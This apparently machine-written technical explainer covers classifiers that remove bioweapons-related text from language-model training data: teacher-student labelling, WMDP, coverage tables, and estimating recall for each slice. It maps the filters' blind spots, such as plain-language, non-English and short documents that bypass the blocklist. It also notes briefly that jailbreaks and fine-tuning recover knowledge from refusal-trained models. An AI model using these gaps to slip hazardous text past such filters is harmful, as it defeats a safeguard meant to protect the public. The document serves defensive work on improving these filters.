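# How classifiers that filter hazardous training text cope with new domains, languages and wording

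## How a small hazard classifier is made, and why unfamiliar text defeats it

A large language model learns from a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, most of them web pages. A few contain knowledge the developer does not want the model to have, such as laboratory techniques that would help someone make a biological weapon. Some developers therefore try to remove these documents before training. The corpus is too large for people to read, so developers use a hazard classifier, a small, inexpensive model that reads each document and outputs a number for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge.

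The classifier learned from labelled examples, mostly from English web pages or from one kind of document, such as scientific papers. The corpus it filters also holds patents, forum posts, pages in dozens of languages and reworded copies of all of these. A gap between the text a classifier trained on and the text it is used on is called a distribution shift. Because of it, a classifier that does very well on text like its training examples can miss much of the hazardous text in the corpus.

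### Why developers remove text before training

Besides filtering the training text, a developer can keep a model from sharing dangerous knowledge by training it to refuse, screening what users type, or trying to erase the knowledge afterwards ("unlearning"). Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that these methods leave the knowledge inside the model, where a user can get at it with a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals) or by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen text). This problem is worst for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, says that a jailbroken model is not much help if it never learned the subject.

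How much filtering helps depends on what the filtered model is compared with. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, reports that models trained on filtered text still knew less about the filtered subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it than an unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, found a more modest benefit from filtering whole documents. Their filtered model needed about 1.5 times as much medical text to recover its lost knowledge as a model that had gone through unlearning. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user pastes into the prompt.

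Filtering practice varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described filters for personal data and sexual content, and listed "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" among future plans.

### Teacher and student

A simple filter that takes little compute is a blocklist, a list of keywords that marks documents for removal or closer review. On its own, it is imprecise because hazardous and harmless science use the same words. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes this point about dual-use knowledge in general, arguing that keywords can't separate hazardous from harmless knowledge because the two share concepts and causal structure as well as vocabulary. Filtering therefore also requires a way to judge what a document teaches.

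A large language model can label training text, but labeling a large collection this way is expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort a big collection of educational web pages by school grade, and estimated that having a commercial model label all of it would cost about $46 million. They instead used the method nearly everyone uses, in which a large model, the teacher, labels a sample, and a small model, the student, learns to imitate those labels and then scores everything.

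The best-known method comes from a quality filter, which picks out good text instead of removing dangerous text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) took 460,000 random pages from one web crawl and had the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 score each from 0 to 5 for educational value. A student model was then trained to predict those scores. It consisted of an encoder, which turns a text into a vector of numbers, and a head, a small trainable layer that turns the vector into a score. The team kept 50,000 of the labelled pages out of training and chose the version of the student that agreed best with Llama on those pages. Scoring the full corpus of 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) took 6,000 GPU hours, and 1.3 trillion tokens passed the filter.

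The 50,000 test pages came from the same crawl as the training pages, and Llama had labelled both sets. A high score therefore meant only that the student agreed with Llama on the kind of text it was trained on. The test did not measure whether Llama's labels were correct or how the student would perform on text from elsewhere.

Rathi and Radford applied the same procedure to medicine. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 128,000 documents, roughly three quarters of them academic papers, and the student was a linear head on a 224-million-parameter encoder. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels noticeably weakened the resulting filter. A strong document classifier trained on a weak one's labels performed worse than the weak one, so a student that classifies whole documents should not be expected to correct its teacher's mistakes.

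Student size also matters, though standard scores can fail to show it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes two students of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters that learned from the same labels and got similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently. Adding back the documents that the larger student rated highly gave the most consistent benchmark gains, which means the smaller one had been discarding useful text. Running the larger student over everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers instead used a cascade, in which early stages that need little compute discard most documents and the larger model processes only the rest.

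### Scores, thresholds and prevalence

The student outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

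Strict filtering can also remove much of the acceptable text. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues needed a corpus with nothing above elementary-school level. They set their filters so strictly that none of the harder passages in their validation set got through, but the filters also removed about 65% of the genuine elementary passages.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of all documents that are hazardous. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hazardous, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.94. On 100,000 documents of which 500 are hazardous, the same classifier catches 450 of them and also flags 995 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 31% and its F1 to 0.46. F1 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how much harmless text a filter will remove from a real corpus.

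Topics can easily be this rare in real text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measured how common some harmless topics are in web text and found astronomy at 0.53%, the programming language Rust at 0.22% and Chinese at 0.15%. Weapons-related science is presumably rarer than astronomy.

The same paper gives a formula for how much unwanted material remains when the developer replaces each removed document with a fresh one. If a share q of documents contains the material, the remaining density, relative to no filtering, is (1 − recall) / (1 − q × recall). In the paper's example, chess games that contain a check, q is about 0.94, and a recall of 90% still leaves two thirds of the original density because most of the replacements also contain checks. When q is 0.5%, the same recall leaves almost exactly 10%. When a hazard is rare, the model therefore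 learns it mainly from the documents the filter missed, so recall is the main thing to measure.

### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Research on hazard filters is difficult because a public test of weapons knowledge would itself teach that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using proxy questions. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its first version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions go beyond textbook science but stop short of real weapons instructions, testing knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. Experts removed any questions they judged too sensitive. To check the proxy, the team kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

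The benchmark was still in use in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested a new unlearning method on it, but it has known faults. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology part. Three language models answered 405 of that part's 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so some later work reports only the other 868.

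The documents that come with WMDP matter more to a filter builder than the questions do. The biology set pairs 24,453 papers related to the questions with 66,360 papers on general biology, all from the medical database PubMed. The cybersecurity set consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, which a language model rated for offensive content. The biology labels are about as good as public labels get, but they are all on scientific papers. A student model trained only on them learns to tell hazardous papers from harmless ones, but gets no examples of hazardous lecture transcripts or forum posts. O'Brien and colleagues warned of this problem and added labelled web pages to their own training set because of it.

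### Three things that can change

The probability of meeting a text x with correct label y equals p(x) times p(y | x), and also p(y) times p(x | y). Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, define three kinds of shift by letting one factor in either product change while the other stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** means that new texts look different from the training texts, while the right label for any given text stays the same. Suppose a student has learned to find texts that teach bread baking, using only English recipe pages as examples. A change of domain would be a patent on a process for fermenting cereal dough. A change of language would be a Polish recipe for rye bread. A paraphrase would be one of the original recipes retold as a grandmother's letter, with no ingredient list. All three teach bread baking and should get a high score. A label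 flip occurs if the student gives the original recipe a high score and the letter a low one, because the verdict changes even though the meaning is the same.

**Prior shift** means that hazards become more or less common, while hazardous and harmless texts each look as they did before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that it is also called label shift or class-prior change. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of taking a medical study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and applying its results to the general population. The half-hazardous test set above creates the same mismatch. At a fixed threshold, pure prior shift changes precision but not recall.

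**Concept shift** means that the correct label for the same text changes. In Damke and Hüllermeier's example, whether a news story counts as local depends on where the newspaper is. This happens to a hazard filter when its developer redraws the line between acceptable and hazardous text. The old labels are then wrong, and someone has to redo them.

Real slices (parts of the corpus defined by source, language or form) tend to mix these three kinds of shift. For example, virology papers look unlike web pages and are also far more likely to be hazardous. Distinguishing the three is still useful because they need different fixes. A new threshold can correct for prior shift, but not for a student model's inability to process Polish.

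Covariate shift defeats a student most directly, because the labels don't determine how it should score unfamiliar text. Many rules would fit the bread examples equally well, such as "mentions flour, yeast and an oven" or "has an ingredient list followed by numbered steps". Training doesn't favour the rule a person would have wanted, and the difference only shows on text where the rules give different answers, such as the grandmother's letter. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that if some of the new texts lie outside the range of the old ones, the average label that the old data implies for the new texts is arbitrary. Any success on texts outside that range comes from the encoder, if it happens to place a Polish recipe near an English one. Correct scoring in a language for which the student saw no labels is called cross-lingual transfer, and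 it is not guaranteed. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb's English-trained student fitted Portuguese pages poorly, and describes a replacement trained on 110,000 labelled Portuguese pages.

### How a good average hides a bad slice

In this example with invented numbers, 80% of the hazardous documents in a corpus are English web pages, 12% are scientific papers and 8% are in other languages, and a filter's recall differs between the three groups.

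| Slice | Share of hazardous documents | Recall | Caught, per 100 hazardous | Missed, per 100 hazardous | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 80% | 95% | 76.0 | 4.0 | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 12% | 80% | 9.6 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Non-English text | 8% | 40% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 43% |
| All | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8 | 11.2 | 100% |

Overall recall is 88.8%, but non-English documents, the smallest slice, account for about 43% of the misses. That is more than English web pages account for, even though they include ten times as many hazardous documents. A reader would hardly notice this weakness from overall recall, which would be 85.6% if the filter caught no non-English documents and 93.6% if it caught them all. On a test set with no non-English documents, recall would be 93%.

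### What other classifiers can and cannot tell us

Few people have tested hazard filters directly on unfamiliar text, so much of the evidence comes from two related kinds of classifier, neither of which is a perfect substitute.

Quality filters are built the same way, often on the same encoders, and there are many more of them. If an English-trained quality student makes errors on Portuguese, there is good reason to worry that an English-trained hazard student will too, though the size of the error may differ. A quality filter ranks documents by a common trait that comes in degrees, and when it wrongly drops a good page, plenty of others remain. FineWeb's filter kept about 9% of its corpus. A hazard filter has to find rare documents, and each one it misses goes into training. Even a small amount of missed text can have an effect. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French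 from stray French phrases in an English corpus.

Because hazardous text is rare, a filter's misses are also hard to count. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents for extremist text but could not recheck all the documents its models had discarded, and it expected a smaller random check to give a poor estimate because there would be so little to find. If one document in a thousand is hazardous and a filter catches 90% of those, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of the documents it let through should expect to find only one miss. People building a quality filter can sample a few thousand pages and see plenty of both good and bad pages.

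Guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot, are closer in subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took the scorer for Anthropic's experimental filter from a guard-model method. But a guard model mostly reads short requests and replies, some of them from people trying to fool it, and it often has to infer the user's intent. A hazard filter reads long documents whose authors mostly never thought about filters. Their intentions hardly matter, since a well-meant review article can teach the same technique as a malicious one. Tests on guard models are good evidence that rewording or a change of language can flip a verdict, but weak evidence about how often that happens in a training corpus.

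## Comparing the labelled sample with the corpus and filling the gaps

A developer can predict many of a student classifier's weak points before training it by making a coverage table. Each row lists the number of documents in one slice of the corpus, alongside separate counts of the hazardous and harmless labelled examples from that slice. A slice with millions of documents and no labelled examples is the kind of gap to look for.

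### What to count

The table should record source, language, form and length. The source is often already known, because a collection of papers or patents is usually named. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which describes a scientific training corpus, used the document type that came with a source wherever there was one. It used a 7-billion-parameter model only to classify ambiguous documents as books or papers.

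Web pages rarely come with such information, and web addresses are a poor substitute because so many sites are small. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted 14.7 million sites with at most a thousand documents each in one 200-billion-token sample. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, the formats including academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They then trained two small classifiers to tag every page, using a million labels from a small Llama model and 80,000 better ones from a model with 405 billion parameters. They released these classifiers, so a filter builder can tabulate an English web corpus by format without designing new categories or classifiers. The classifiers use an English encoder, so the builder has to identify each page's language first.

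Clustering the documents by their embeddings, instead of sorting them into categories, and looking for clusters without labels finds missing subjects but mostly not missing forms. Wettig and colleagues measured how closely such clusters matched their own categories, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings. The match was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format, and going from 24 clusters to 576 hardly changed either number. A hazard filter has more need to find missing forms, since its labels usually cover the hazardous subject well and the forms badly.

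The count should also come after any quality filter, because quality filters change the mix of topics and formats. When Wettig and colleagues sampled pages at random but matched the mix that FineWeb's educational filter produces, they got 84% of that filter's average benchmark gain. A table of the raw crawl would therefore describe a rather different corpus from the one the hazard classifier scores.

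Six sources, ten languages, eight forms and three lengths already make 1,440 cells, most of them empty for uninteresting reasons. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes how to keep the list of gaps short. A pattern, such as "patent, any language, any length", fixes some properties and leaves the others open. Its coverage is the number of labelled items that match it, and it is uncovered if that number is below a chosen minimum. The developer lists only maximal uncovered patterns, meaning those that become covered as soon as any one of their fixed properties is left open. If the sample has no patents, the list includes "patents" but not "long Polish patents". It includes "Polish forum posts" only if the sample has enough Polish documents and enough forum posts, but too few that are both.

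Asudeh and colleagues cite a statistical rule of thumb that sets the minimum at about 30 examples, or 20 to 50 for a small subgroup. They tested it on criminal records by training a model to predict reoffending from sex, age, race and marital status. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 76% however many Hispanic women were in the training data. Its accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% when the data included none of them and rose as the researchers added some back, with the gains slowing at around 40. The results for this subgroup are rough because the test group had only 20 women, and documents vary in far more ways than these four attributes. Thirty examples is better treated as the threshold below which a cell counts as empty than as a target.

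There is less evidence that filling cells helps text filters in the same way. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three Arabic quality classifiers, trained on different combinations of datasets, with human judgments. On pages from raw web archives, one did poorly and another moderately. The classifier that agreed best with people had web-archive text among its low-quality training examples. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it, because the three training sets also differed in other ways.

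### The labels behind the Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues describe their labels in enough detail for a reader to build the coverage table. Their expert labels are the WMDP biology papers from the previous section, and they call the hazardous ones "proxy" papers. The text to be filtered came mostly from DCLM, an English web corpus, which supplied 500 billion tokens. For a shorter final stage of training, called annealing, the team mixed more DCLM with papers, Wikipedia, StackExchange (question-and-answer sites) and Flan (a collection of short tasks such as translation). The lengths below are the paper's token counts divided by its document counts.

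| Part of the corpus | Documents | Mean length in tokens | Labels taken from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM main stage, two or more blocklist terms | 34.5 million | 1,220 for all DCLM | about 75,000 |
| DCLM main stage, fewer terms | 375.4 million | 1,220 for all DCLM | none |
| Papers from Semantic Scholar | 31.1 million | 370 | none, but 90,813 PubMed papers are similar |
| Flan | 28.6 million | 290 | none |
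| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | 600 | none |
| StackExchange | 2.5 million | 570 | none |

The labelled papers are much longer than those in the corpus, although papers look like the best-covered source in the table. The typical "paper" in the corpus has 370 tokens, about the length of an abstract, and the two removed examples that O'Brien and colleagues print from this source are abstracts. The labelled proxy papers average at least 6,000 tokens, judging by the size of the team's fine-tuning runs on them. The student therefore learned from full papers but had to judge mostly summaries. This mismatch may do little damage, since an abstract rarely contains a protocol, but a table that compared only sources would not have shown it.

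The larger problem, as O'Brien and colleagues had warned, is that hazardous text also comes in forms other than papers. They took three steps to address it.

A Llama model rewrote every proxy paper and a sample of the general biology papers three times each, as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article. Its prompts included example rewrites from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They added documents from economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity as harmless examples. A hacking guide counts as harmless because the filter is only for biology, so anyone reusing the labels for a broader filter would have to relabel such documents. The paper gives no separate count for these additions, but it lists 74,016 original harmless documents. WMDP supplied only 66,360 general biology papers, so at least 7,656 documents must have come from elsewhere.

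They also tuned a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B until it did well on the validation set, then used it to label about 75,000 DCLM documents. Llama labelled 8,538 of them, roughly 11%, as hazardous. This is the only one of the three measures that adds real text from the corpus. It also corrects a fault in the general biology papers. WMDP's makers used keywords to keep the benchmark's topics out of those papers, so a student trained on papers alone could do well just by detecting the keywords. The web documents that Llama labelled harmless all contain at least two blocklist terms, so they provide examples of harmless text with suspicious vocabulary.

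In the training split the labels add up as follows.

| Kind of labelled document | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and texts | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

Nine in ten of the hazardous examples are still papers or rewrites of papers. The last column also shows that rewrites are mostly hazardous and everything else is mostly harmless, so a student can reduce its training error by treating lecture-like prose, or the habits of the Llama rewriter, as a sign of hazard. Earlier rewrites presumably ended with offers to transform more texts, since the rewriting prompt for articles forbids such offers. Whether the student learned any such shortcut is unknown. Rewriting enough harmless papers to bring the rewrites' hazardous share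 down to that of the originals would have been an easy remedy.

The labels also follow different rules in different rows. Proxy papers are labelled hazardous because WMDP's makers selected them, whereas web pages are labelled hazardous if Llama judged them so. Llama's prompt told it to mark borderline cases as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. This may have contributed to a later problem, in which news stories about the pandemic's economic effects were common among the web pages wrongly removed.

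### Why rewrites of one paper stay together

The team divided its labelled documents into training, validation and test splits, with about 30,000 documents in each of the last two, and kept all rewrites of a paper in the same split as the paper. If they had shuffled all the documents instead, the lecture version of a paper on an unusual strain of baker's yeast might have ended up in training and the exam version in the test. Both versions mention the same strain, temperatures and results, so a student model could have scored the exam version correctly by matching those details, and this would have been counted as recognising the subject in a new form. Because each hazardous paper had three rewrites, almost every hazardous paper in the test would have had another version in training.

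Grouping by source document doesn't catch every leak. DCLM also contains scientific papers, so a web copy of a labelled paper could end up in a different split from the original. Searching for near-duplicates before splitting would find such copies. The usual method is MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of each document's word sequences. *Data Darwinism Part I* reports using it on its own corpus and removing 22% of the documents. MinHash relies on shared wording, so it will generally miss a thorough rewrite. The developer therefore has to record which document each rewrite came from.

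### From papers to a blocklist

The blocklist came from the same papers. Llama 3.3 70B read each of the 15,231 proxy papers in the training split and listed scientific terms unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In a second round, the model checked each term separately and kept only those relevant to biological risk.

The team then dropped terms that are common throughout biology. They set a cut-off, the pos-ratio, at 0.4 after trying several values on the validation set, which they say means that proxy papers account for at least 40% of the occurrences of every remaining term. General biology papers outnumber proxy papers by more than three to one in the training split, so a term equally common in both would have a little over 20% of its occurrences in proxy papers. To reach 40%, it has to be more than twice as common in proxy papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues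 print a random sample that includes "firefly luciferase" and "dulbecco's modified eagle medium" (a liquid for growing cells), but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

In the two-stage version of the filter, a document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, and the student scores only the rest. About 92% of the main web corpus falls below this threshold. English scientific papers therefore influenced the pipeline in three ways. They supplied most of the student's hazardous examples, determined which documents the student scores, and determined which web pages Llama labelled, because O'Brien and colleagues drew those 75,000 pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged.

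A web page that explains a technique in everyday words, or in Polish, probably contains fewer than two of the listed terms, so it enters the training data without reaching the student. The same two-term requirement kept such pages out of the labelled examples and the test set. The student therefore had no chance to learn from them, and the blocklist's 98% recall on the test set includes web pages it could not have missed. Some foreign-language text does reach the student, but only because gene codes, product names and Latin species names look alike in many languages. Short documents are also more likely to bypass the student, because a 60-word forum post has far fewer chances to contain two listed terms than a 6,000-word paper.

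The blocklist exists to save computation, but by the paper's own figures the saving is small compared with the computation used to train the language model. Scoring the flagged 8.4% of the main corpus took about 7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At the same number of operations per document, scoring the whole corpus would take about 8 × 10²⁰, or 2.6% of the training computation. The flagged documents are probably longer than average, so the true share is likely lower, and it would be lower still for a larger model trained on the same text. A developer worried about plain-language or foreign-language documents could reasonably score every document, at least in the slices where the blocklist flags almost nothing.

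### What the countermeasures leave open

The label set has no source of patents and no documents chosen to cover other languages, and its only forum posts are those in DCLM that happened to contain two technical terms. The filter made errors on sources without labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few removed documents from each source and judged most of those from StackExchange to be mistakes, including a question about protecting .NET program code from copying. The filter also removed a set of French translation exercises from Flan, and the team suggests that training the student only on English may be a cause. These checks covered only small samples of removed documents, and nobody looked for hazardous documents that the filter had kept.

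Rewriting changes a document's form much more than its vocabulary or level. The prompts for articles and lectures require graduate-level text that keeps all technical terminology and numerical data, so the results still read like scientists' writing with rhetorical questions added. They may well help the student model with real lecture transcripts, but they are less likely to help with a hobbyist's post full of abbreviations and nicknames for equipment.

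Each rewrite also kept its paper's label, and O'Brien and colleagues don't describe checking whether the label still fits. The risk seems greatest for exams. Ten multiple-choice questions can't cover everything in a 6,000-token paper, and the part that made the paper hazardous may be missing. If it is, the student learns to flag harmless virology exams. Rathi and Radford's label-flipping test showed that wrong labels do substantial damage. A developer who copies the method should have the teacher judge every rewrite without being shown the original's label, then discard any that it labels differently. A person should also read a few dozen rewrites of each form.

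How much any of this helped is unknown. The paper's comparison of filters varies whether the blocklist runs alone or is followed by the student in each phase of training. It doesn't vary the labels, so it can't separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the web documents or the other fields. An experiment could do so by training one student on papers only, a separate student on papers plus each countermeasure, and one on everything, then testing them all on real lectures, forum posts and patents labelled by people. This would take little compute, because it needs only several small students and no new language models. From the counts, I would guess that the web labels helped most, because they are the only measure that adds real documents from the corpus, but no one has reported such an experiment.

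A student also learns from the text its encoder was pretrained on. ModernBERT-large, the encoder that O'Brien and colleagues used, did worse on medical text than an encoder that Rathi and Radford pretrained on half PubMed papers and half educational web pages. Rathi and Radford also changed the architecture and training objective, so the text mix explains only part of the difference. It still helps to record beside each row whether the encoder's pretraining included that kind of text. Pretraining doesn't need labels, and unlabelled patents are much easier to get than labelled ones.

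### A filled table and an order of work

The next table describes an invented corpus of 100 million documents. A developer can estimate how many documents in each slice are hazardous by having the teacher model label a few thousand of them. If it finds no hazardous documents in a slice, the developer can use the rate from the most similar slice. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to rank the rows.

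| Slice | Documents | Guessed hazardous | Share flagged by an English blocklist | Labels: hazardous / harmless | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English papers, full text | 2 million | 10,000 | 60% | 5,000 / 20,000 | covered |
| English web articles | 60 million | 6,000 | 8% | 900 / 7,000 | partly covered |
| English abstracts | 8 million | 4,000 | 35% | 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Chinese papers | 1 million | 5,000 | 3% | 0 / 0 | 2 |
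| English patents | 1.5 million | 3,000 | 20% | 0 / 0 | 3 |
| Long PDFs, many languages | 0.5 million | 2,000 | 25% | 0 / 10 | 4 |
| Web pages in other languages | 15 million | 1,500 | 1% | 0 / 0 | 5 |
| English forum posts | 12 million | 600 | 1% | 0 / 200 | 6 |

Half of the guessed hazardous documents are in slices with no hazardous labels. The developer should check the blocklist column before labelling anything, because labels don't help with documents that never reach the student. Chinese papers, forum posts and foreign web pages should skip the blocklist and go directly to the student. For English web articles, the developer should have the teacher label a random sample of the unflagged 92%, since all 900 hazardous labels in that row came from flagged pages.

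After that, the developer mostly fills the gaps in order of the guessed number of hazardous documents, adjusted for the work of labelling them. Abstracts come before Chinese papers because they take very little work. The developer cuts them out of papers that already have labels and has the teacher judge them again, since the paper's label will be wrong for many of them. Chinese papers and English patents need new labels, starting with 30 to 50 hazardous examples each and a larger number of harmless ones that share their vocabulary.

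Long PDFs can account for much more of a corpus than this row does. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes a dataset made entirely from PDFs, with more than 3 trillion tokens in over a thousand languages. An encoder like ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into pieces and removed a document if any piece scored above the threshold. The teacher should label each piece of a long PDF separately, because a single label on a 300-page manual doesn't show which piece led to it.

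Some documents fill several gaps at once. Asudeh and colleagues choose what to collect by repeatedly picking the combination of properties that fills the most remaining gaps. By that rule, a long Chinese patent is a good choice because it counts towards patents, Chinese text and long documents. Only a test can show whether a student model trained on it does any better on short English patents.

Forum posts come last because finding hazardous ones takes a lot of labelling. If one post in 20,000 is hazardous, the teacher would have to label about 600,000 random posts to find 30. Searching for posts that resemble known hazardous documents takes far less labelling, but it mostly finds posts that use the same words, a limitation Llama's web labels already had. Rewriting is a sensible stopgap, provided the model is prompted to drop the technical terms, the opposite of what O'Brien and colleagues'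 prompt did.

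## Measuring recall separately for each kind of text

A coverage table shows where a student classifier is likely to miss hazards, but not how many it misses. To measure that, a developer needs people who know the subject well enough to judge real documents from each kind of text, including those the filter would keep.

Overall accuracy, the share of all documents that a filter handles correctly, is no substitute for recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Because so few of the comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. The keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate, but its recall was only 33%.

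### Why a random sample contains too few hazards

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the developer only has to label a random sample of the removed documents. To measure recall, the developer also has to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter missed, which are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

Suppose 0.05% of the documents in a slice are hazardous. A random sample of 10,000 documents will contain five of them on average, but about one sample in eight will contain two or fewer. If a sample contains five and the filter catches four, its measured recall is 80%. This is weak evidence, since a filter with a true recall of 60% would catch at least four out of five about a third of the time.

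A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. If a random sample contains n hazards and the filter catches a share p of them, the Wilson interval for recall is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a classifier catches 180 of 200 hazards, this gives a range of about 85.1% to 93.4%. The last column below shows how many random documents someone would have to label to find that many hazards at 0.05% prevalence.

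| Caught / hazards in sample | Measured recall | 95% Wilson interval | Random documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% | 10,000 |
| 18 / 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | 40,000 |
| 180 / 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 400,000 |
| 1,800 / 2,000 | 90% | 88.6% to 91.2% | 4 million |

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small samples. For a filter that catches 20 hazards out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 test items the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. However, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found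 that Wilson's coverage fell to 89% with 11 items and a true score of 95%. A developer testing a good filter on a dozen hazards from one slice is in roughly that situation. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a safer choice in such cases because, although wider, it almost always reaches its stated coverage.

All these formulas assume that the test documents are independent, but rewrites of the same paper are not, nor are chunks of the same manual. The simplest remedy is to include only one version of each source document in the test.

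### Sampling by score and weighting the labels

Stratified sampling finds more hazardous documents for the same number of labels. The developer sorts a slice into bands by classifier score, then labels a large share of the documents in bands where hazards are common and a small share elsewhere. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each labelled document by one divided by its chance of selection. If the developer labelled one document in 100 from a band, each hazardous document found there counts as 100.

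Here is an invented slice of a million English patents, with 5,000 labels.

| Score band | Documents | Labelled | Weight | Hazards found | Estimated hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Just below it | 16,000 | 800 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Low | 180,000 | 1,800 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The filter removed 40 of the 44 hazards in the sample, or 91%. That overstates its recall, because the sample over-represents documents above the threshold. Weighting the documents to correct for this gives an estimated 400 hazards caught out of 560, or 71% recall. Without the single hazard from the low band, the estimate would have been 87%.

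An estimate that depends so heavily on one document needs a wide interval. A common rule of thumb, the Kish effective sample size, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 21, so the 44 hazards provide about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones. Using 21 as the sample size in the Wilson formula gives an interval of roughly 50% to 86%.

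Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the lowest band as free of hazards. Finding none in a sample of 2,000 documents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a hazard rate of up to 0.15%. At that rate, the band would contain about 1,200 hazards and recall would be 23%. To rule out more than 50 hazards there, the developer would need to label about 48,000 documents from the band and find no hazards. In practice a large model has to do most of this labelling.

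Several teams have measured how much labelling stratified sampling saves, though none of them worked on hazard filters. Wei and colleagues estimated how many toxic comments their keyword filter had kept, and the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of documents, labelling a small pilot sample in every band, then using the remaining labels where the pilot shows the most uncertainty. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what their filter kept. Hazards would be far rarer, so the saving could differ. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. With 60 labels from each of ten score bands, the recall estimate varied by 0.014 from sample to sample, compared with 0.034 under random sampling.

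The wage classifier scored most wage paragraphs above 0.9 and hardly any below 0.6, so its scores were a good guide to where to look. A hazard classifier's own scores are least helpful in the slices where it performs worst. If an English-trained student scores every Polish patent near zero, all the Polish hazards end up in the lowest band with everything else. The developer can instead form the bands with a second model, such as a classifier on a multilingual encoder. Wei and colleagues similarly tested the keyword filter using bands from a separate language model. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every document has some chance of selection and people make the final judgments.

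Developers can also sample without score bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at the image-sharing site Pinterest, which gives each item a selection probability that rises with its views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item eligible. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. The developer of a hazard filter has no views to count and can leave that factor out.

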